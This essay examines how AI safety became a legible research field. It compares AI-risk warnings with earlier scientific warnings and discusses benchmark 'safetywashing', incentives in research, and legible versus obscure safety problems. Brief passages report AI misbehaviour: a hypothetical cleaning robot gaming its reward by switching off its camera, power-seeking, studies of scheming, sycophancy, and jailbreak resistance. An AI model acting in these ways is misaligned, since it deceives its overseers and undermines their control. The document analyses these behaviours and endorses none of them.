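Britain had its own scare in 2003, when Prince Charles raised concerns about grey goo and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for urgent research on whether nanoparticles harm health or the environment, and for rules to limit people's exposure to them. It found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-copying machines were possible, and no interest in them among mainstream scientists. Putting nanoparticles first was sensible, since companies were already selling them. But the lack of mainstream interest was weak evidence that self-copying machines were impossible, because by 2004 a chemist who took assemblers seriously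 risked being counted among the lunatic fringe.

By then Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", and the Foresight Institute had begun to talk less about replication and more about benefits. The change didn't help much, and Foresight received no federal money. Even so, Granqvist and Laurila found that scientists never fully got rid of Drexler's meaning of "nanotechnology", because the public had learned it from novels and newspapers, which scientists didn't control.

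Whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible is still an open question. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on it. The 2020 chemistry paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* credits Drexler with the concept but describes molecular machines as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### Publicity, overconfidence and money

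Luke Muehlhauser studied the early growth of several fields for Open Philanthropy, choosing them partly for their resemblance to research on AI risk. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Both fields grew very slowly. He thinks advocates in both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. By one cryonicist's account, specialists in preserving tissue at low temperatures changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out.

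Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this mattered. Perhaps both fields stayed small simply because scientists doubted their central claims were feasible. That would be the most respectable explanation, and it is hard to rule out in Drexler's case. It fits Sagan's case less well, because other climate scientists continued to study his hypothesis.

Going to the public first seems to have hurt Sagan, since his co-authors signed the same paper and kept their reputations. But he also drew the boldest political conclusions and had been a television star since 1980, and either may also have hurt him. Drexler didn't strictly go to the public first, since his journal article came five years before his popular book, but the book was far better known.

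Overconfidence damages a scientist's standing most when an event exposes it, as the Kuwaiti fires did for Sagan. Drexler gave no dates by which his forecasts could be proved wrong. Smalley declared assemblers impossible on the basis of a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. He seems to have lost no standing for it, apparently because a careless argument does less damage to a Nobel laureate than to an engineer without a university post.

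The evidence that money mattered is strongest for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute says that Smalley attacked Drexler's idea because Joy's essay threatened government funding, and Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, makes a similar complaint about a "funding coalition" that feared public concern. Both are interested parties, but Drexler's letter quotes Smalley as saying that people shouldn't let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology. The timing fits this explanation less well. Granqvist and Laurila trace Smalley's attacks back to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, ten months before Joy's essay, when he was still asking for the funding. Other scientists had been mocking Drexler since the early 1990s, when there was hardly any funding to protect.

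Warnings of nuclear winter threatened military interests rather than anyone's research grants, and the American government paid for more studies of it. Ten years later, Sagan and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb who had been one of his fiercest opponents, both spoke at a scientific meeting on asteroids. According to Skeptic, both men supported a survey of dangerous asteroids, although Teller refused to meet Sagan. Sagan was as famous as ever, but his warning about asteroids didn't require anyone to give up weapons, and Teller hoped to test weapons against asteroids.

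People who warned about AI in the 2000s had all three of these problems. They published on their own websites, some of them wrote with great certainty, and their argument implied that success in AI research would be dangerous. The argument gained credibility anyway. The main difference from Drexler's case is probably that the technology arrived. AI researchers who had dismissed superintelligence as remote watched their own systems improve year after year, while nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Drexler later joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote about AI.

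### Six warnings compared

| Warning | Venue | Endorsers | Checkable evidence | Interests threatened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | *Science* | Leading researchers, National Academy of Sciences | Tumours in hamsters; no human cases | The signers' own research | Moratorium, then rules; the danger proved small |
| Asteroid impacts, 1980 | *Science* | A Nobel physicist, later NASA panels | Iridium, craters, telescope counts | Few | Ridicule, then a NASA search |
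| Nuclear winter, 1983 | *Parade*, then *Science* | Sagan and atmospheric scientists | Volcanic cooling, climate models, later wildfires | Nuclear strategy | Still under study; Sagan lost some standing |
| Molecular nanotechnology, 1986 | Popular book | Few chemists; Joy | Enzymes as a precedent; no assembler | Nanotechnology funding | Scientists kept the word and excluded Drexler |
| Mirror life, 2024 | *Science* and a long technical report | 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates | Immunology and ecology; no mirror cell | A few laboratories, including the authors' | Researchers agreed not to build it |
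| AI, since the 2000s | Websites, then conferences, *Science* and *Nature* | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, governments | Little at first; later experiments and break-ins | AI companies and researchers | Widely credible but disputed |

The three earlier warnings in the table that scientists acted on all appeared in *Science* first, and the two that damaged their authors' standing did not. This is weak evidence that appearing there first helps a warning succeed, because such a pattern can easily arise by chance. There are ten ways to pick three cases out of five, so a trait that belongs to three of them at random has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the three successes exactly. Someone who checks five unrelated traits of this kind has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one perfect match.

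The venue also depends on the other columns. The editors of *Science* could publish the iridium work because it reported measurements, but they would hardly have printed a chapter of *Engines of Creation*. The outcomes differ in kind. Sagan lost some respect, but his warning left an active research question, while Drexler lost his place in the field and his idea went largely unfunded.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. These five are famous because something dramatic happened, and historians knew the outcome before they looked for causes. Many other scientists must have published warnings of disaster in respectable journals and received no answer. The 1992 letter about mirror life was one such warning until people rediscovered it. A fairer test would start from every warning of catastrophe that appeared in, say, *Science* and the popular press in a given decade, record how each was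 published and who supported it, and only then find out what happened to the warning and its author.

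## What the field gained by becoming understandable, and what status competition cost it

Chemists who read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* found little in it that they could test in their own laboratories. AI researchers could say much the same about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, until people who shared some of his worries restated them as ordinary machine-learning problems. Outsiders could then understand the problems and check the results by standards they already used. AI safety gained recruits and useful critics. It also became a field in which people compete for papers, posts and attention, and some of its members think this draws effort away from the problems that matter most.

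### From paperclips to a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) barely discussed superintelligence. Three of the six people who wrote it worked at Google Brain, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and the others came from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without "extreme scenarios", which can lead to imprecise speculation. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

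"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. A designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object on the floor. Or the learning may go wrong, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, or applies in a factory what it learned in an office.

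Bostrom's paperclip machine, like the robot that breaks the vase, has an objective that covers one thing and leaves it indifferent to everything else, but researchers can experiment on the robot. One obvious remedy is to penalise changes to the room, so that the robot maximises *R* − λ*d*(*s*, *s*₀), where *R* is the reward for cleaning, *d* measures how far the current state *s* is from the starting state *s*₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues explained that this fails because the robot would resist every change to the room, including changes that people make. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing would be better, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that freezes while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

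The team treated Omohundro's worry about machines that acquire power in a similar way. An existing measure called empowerment counts, in bits, how precisely an agent can control what happens next, and a designer could penalise the agent for empowerment. But the measure counts a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes as a single bit, because the button has only two settings. The team also suggested experiments for each problem. To study unfamiliar conditions, for instance, researchers could train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and test whether its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

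Amodei and colleagues also did some boundary work. They listed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", described MIRI's work as more philosophical, and contrasted both with their own "empirical study of practical safety problems". Still, they cited both institutes' papers and credited an earlier, informal discussion of side effects by Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher. The scientists who took over the word "nanotechnology" were much less generous to Drexler.

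### How the label became less specific

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the Montreal professor David Krueger suggests that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject more respectable, by widening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. The plan partly worked, but the wider term also attracted people who had no interest in extinction. Krueger later became a research director at Britain's AI safety institute alongside Yarin Gal, who accepted "AI safety" as a description of his own work but not "AI existential safety", a term people had popularised because "AI safety" had lost its original meaning.

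Others tried to separate "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked this because it assumed extinction was a distant danger, and because it lumped AI ethics together with car crashes, although different people worked on them. "Alignment" was another attempt at a more specific name. At least one researcher now seems to find it more respectable than "safety", and recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

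This is one participant's recollection, and the people involved may have chosen practical problems because they found them more useful, rather than as a strategy. *Concrete Problems* gives usefulness as its reason. But if Krueger is right, people on Yudkowsky's own side had already stretched the word "safety", which complicates his complaint that researchers on bias had stretched it to stop efforts against extinction.

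### What AI researchers liked to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, to see how well mainstream researchers received introductions to AI safety. They recruited 28 people from a random selection of authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The participants went through eight texts and talks and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

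In Gates and Burns's study, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, ranked first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked last, though people in effective altruism tended to admire both. The participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more technical introductions written by machine-learning researchers for their peers.

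The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated texts fits what else is known about AI researchers' tastes, but the smaller differences are weak evidence of preference. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking, against 5.4 for the runner-up, and one reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. The runner-up was a talk by Gates, whose name appeared throughout the survey, which could have affected the talk's rating. Everyone also received the same suggested reading order, so an early text could have influenced opinions of later ones.

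Steinhardt's posts barely mention extinction, and readers who discussed *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* on LessWrong saw this as the main problem with the result. An essay unrelated to AI risk could have won. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but would at least learn from Gates's talk that alignment was a real field. Nobody measured whether any of the texts changed a reader's mind.

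Another commenter suggested swapping the authors' names, because researchers might call an argument "speculative" when a stranger makes it and "deep" when a respected colleague does. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's finance paper makes that plausible. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but didn't have the resources to test it. A third commenter feared that the exercise would lead the community to choose arguments for how well they persuade instead of whether they are true.

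### The gains

Becoming understandable helped the field attract newcomers. In late 2025 Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher who had compared the field's early outreach to religious recruitment, now called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The release of ChatGPT during those three years must have caused much of the rise, but newcomers could act on their interest only because the field had problems they knew how to start on.

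The five problems also became a common reference point. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses them to introduce its discussion of safety, alongside a later list that adds monitoring AI systems and the wider setting in which people use them. Critics could be specific too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for what the original definitions had missed. That would have been hard with *Superintelligence*, which had no real cases to compare.

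Experiments on existing models give critics even more to examine. Transformer describes a 2025 paper that compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with research from 50 years ago on language in apes. Its writers took the danger seriously but feared that a close-knit group of worried people would find what they expected. Other researchers can also repeat experiments. Several teams did so with emergent misalignment within months, although Navaie's small sample suggests that independent checks are still rare.

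Officials need something they can measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, can guide policy by showing how capable a model is at some task. One benchmark they studied tests for knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. American officials and legislators had already named those dangers, so the score was relevant to their concerns.

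Recasting worked better for some problems than for others. Scalable oversight, one of the original five, became popular with researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who had links to effective altruism. According to Ren and colleagues, the rest of the AI research community took little interest in it.

### Effort moves to what shows

A doctoral student with a conference deadline has good reason to choose a problem with a dataset and a score. If thousands of people make the same choice, a field can get better at what it measures and neglect what it doesn't. Some people in AI safety think this has happened, though they disagree about which topics get too much attention.

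The usual example in 2025 was mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper about why academics had joined in: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind cut back some of its work on the subject in late 2025.

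Money may explain this as well as visibility does. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had by then spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. When so much money comes from one source, a field can cluster around a few ideas even if nobody is chasing status. Clustering is also reasonable if the popular idea is the most promising one.

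### Safety scores that measure general ability

The best evidence that status competition harmed the field comes from Ren and colleagues, who asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

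For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
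| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

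(A higher score means a safer model on every test, so the last two rows show safety getting worse as models become more capable.)

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability, so a company can raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they think it happens in three ways: people assume that work from a safety team must be safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. One version of a bias test has a 76.8% correlation with general ability, and Google DeepMind reported it as a measure of safety even though the test's designers had presented it only as a point of comparison.

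A score can go wrong in this way even when its definition looks sensible. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, and lower is better. If a model gives confidence *c* and is right in a share *p* of such cases, its expected score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the error in its confidence, and the second depends only on how often it is right. A model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the more accurate one gets the better score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

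Ren and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. MT-Bench tests whether people like a model's answers, which has little to do with whether the model would accept being switched off, so its weakness as an alignment benchmark doesn't discredit the theory. QuALITY is a set of questions for experiments on oversight, and models that read better would be expected to score higher on it. The study also compares different models, and a method that makes one particular model more truthful could be useful even if TruthfulQA tracks ability overall. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has its own views about what the field should study. The correlations are easy to check because the code is public, but they describe models from 2024, and somebody should repeat the study on current ones.

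### Careers that reward volume

Status competition has affected other sciences for longer. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites a study finding that evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had published 22. Between 1974 and 2014, the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as common in the abstracts of biomedical papers, an increase that probably exceeds any real growth in inventiveness.

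*The natural selection of bad science* argues that pressure to publish can damage a field's methods even if nobody cheats. Laboratories that publish more place more of their students in jobs, and the students keep working as they were taught. In the paper's simulations, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. A laboratory that puts in more effort gets fewer false positives but works more slowly. Only positive results on new hypotheses can be published. Old laboratories close, and new ones copy the methods of successful ones with small random changes.

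Comparing two of the laboratories in their paper shows why effort falls. One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true, and both laboratories detect 80% of true effects. The careful one starts a study in 62.5% of rounds and wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses, so it can publish 12.5% of its studies (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05). The careless one starts a study in 76.5% of rounds and wrongly confirms 20% of false hypotheses, so it can publish 26% of its studies. The careless laboratory therefore publishes about two and a half times as many papers, but 69% of its published findings are false, compared with 36% for the careful one.

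Replication didn't solve the problem in the simulations. Effort still collapsed when the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for the original paper, and it collapsed only more slowly when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories always escaped detection, and they ended up at the top.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a mistake in the original code that had stopped the simulated laboratories from acting on their inclination to replicate. Correcting the mistake did not change the original conclusion. In the corrected version, replication became very popular for a while because replications were always publishable, but laboratories did it carelessly. New findings, produced just as carelessly, then became more rewarding.

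Nobody has tested this in AI safety, and it applies only loosely. Many of the field's researchers work for companies or non-profits, where publishing many papers matters less than it does at a university. Machine-learning papers also usually report that a method beats earlier ones, and rarely that a hypothesis is true. But young researchers do compete for a few desirable jobs, and quick work on a popular topic is an obvious way to stand out.

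Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics as partly a competition for public attention and funding, but they don't estimate how much work it wastes.

### When solving a problem might make things worse

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, objects that solving legible problems leaves less time to find and solve obscure ones. He argues that company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI system while it has a safety problem they can see and understand, but may well release one that has only obscure problems. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward. On this view, making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it.

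The obscure problems Dai means are largely philosophical, and he thinks researchers and funders also overlook them. He admits feeling uneasy about Carlsmith going to work at Anthropic, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in alignment. He says the argument came to him as he tried to work out why.

The argument depends on leaders waiting. One commenter doubted that they would, noting that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after its chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". Later events support this doubt. Evan Hubinger said publicly in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and the company kept building more capable models. But nobody has yet had to decide whether to release a superintelligence, and leaders might still be more careful when they face that decision.

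Whether solving a legible problem quickly reduces risk depends on whether leaders would otherwise have delayed release, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a legible problem adds a 10% chance of disaster if it is still unsolved at release. Obscure problems add 30% if the system is released now, but only 20% if it is released two years later, because researchers will have made some progress on them. If leaders would have waited two years for a solution to the legible problem, solving it today raises the risk from 20% to 30%. If they would have released the system anyway, solving it today lowers the risk from 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) to 30%. With these numbers, a quick solution raises the overall risk if the chance that leaders would have waited is above about 41%.

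Other readers distrusted this kind of argument, in which people should avoid doing something good because others might respond badly. Dai answered that people in AI safety already reason this way when they refuse to help make AI more capable. He also discusses an objection he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers often have to solve an easier, legible problem before they can attempt a harder one. For instance, aligning current models may teach them how to align much stronger ones. The commenter who doubted that leaders would wait also suggested that legible problems may be the more important ones, and asked for an example of a problem that had once looked like navel-gazing and later turned out to be urgent. Dai listed some neglected philosophical questions, but the commenter thought most of them could wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction.

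### A tournament for jobs

Researchers have measured only some of these harms, using correlations for benchmarks, publication counts for biologists, and co-authorship figures for the divide between safety and ethics. Nobody has shown that rivalry for jobs makes safety researchers neglect important problems, though someone could study this by tracking what researchers work on before and after a popular benchmark appears in their area. Nor has anybody shown that solving a legible problem ever led a company to release a model sooner. Testing that would probably require companies' internal records of why they released models when they did.

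An example with invented numbers shows how the first cost could arise even if everyone means well. Ten researchers compete for five jobs, each worth 100 points to the person who gets it. Each researcher either works only on visible problems or splits her time between visible and neglected ones. A researcher who splits her time makes the world safer, which is worth 4 points to each of the ten, while one who does only visible work adds 1 point for each of them. The jobs go to the five people with the most visible output, and a lottery settles ties.

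| | The other nine split their time | The other nine do only visible work |
|---|---|---|
| She splits her time | 90 | 13 |
| She does only visible work | 137 | 60 |

If all ten split their time, each has an even chance of a job, worth 50 points on average, and gets 40 points from the safer world. If one of them then switches to visible work, she is certain of a job and her total rises from 90 to 137. Visible work is also the better choice if everyone else is doing it, because she would have no chance of a job if she split her time. So all ten choose it and end up with 60 points each instead of 90. The number of jobs is the same either way, so as a group they gain nothing from the competition.

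Now suppose the employers draw the five names at random from those who have done serious work on neglected problems. If the other nine researchers split their time, a researcher who also splits hers still gets 90 points, while one who does only visible work gets 37. If the other nine do only visible work, a researcher who splits her time is the only candidate and gets 113 points, compared with 10 if she joins them. Splitting is now the best choice whatever the others do, so everyone splits their time and gets 90 points.

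Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, tried a similar rule in a later version of the laboratory model. Funders gave grants at random among laboratories whose methods passed a test of rigour, and the rate of false discoveries fell. The rule worked especially well when journals also published negative results and reviewers caught more mistakes. Without funding that favoured rigour, those two reforms made the published record more accurate but were less likely to change how laboratories worked. The Alignment Journal, which seeks theoretical work and more negative results, is trying something similar on a small scale.

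The example assumes that neglected work does more good than extra visible work. If extra visible work did more good, the original tournament would produce the best result, roughly as people who think legible problems are also the important ones would expect. The example also assumes that employers can recognise serious work on neglected problems. Smaldino and colleagues admit that rigour is difficult to assess, and the value of work on an obscure problem is probably even harder to assess, since outsiders have no standard to check it against. Employers and funders would have to rely on the judgement of people already in the field, and that reliance is one reason outsiders came to distrust AI safety.
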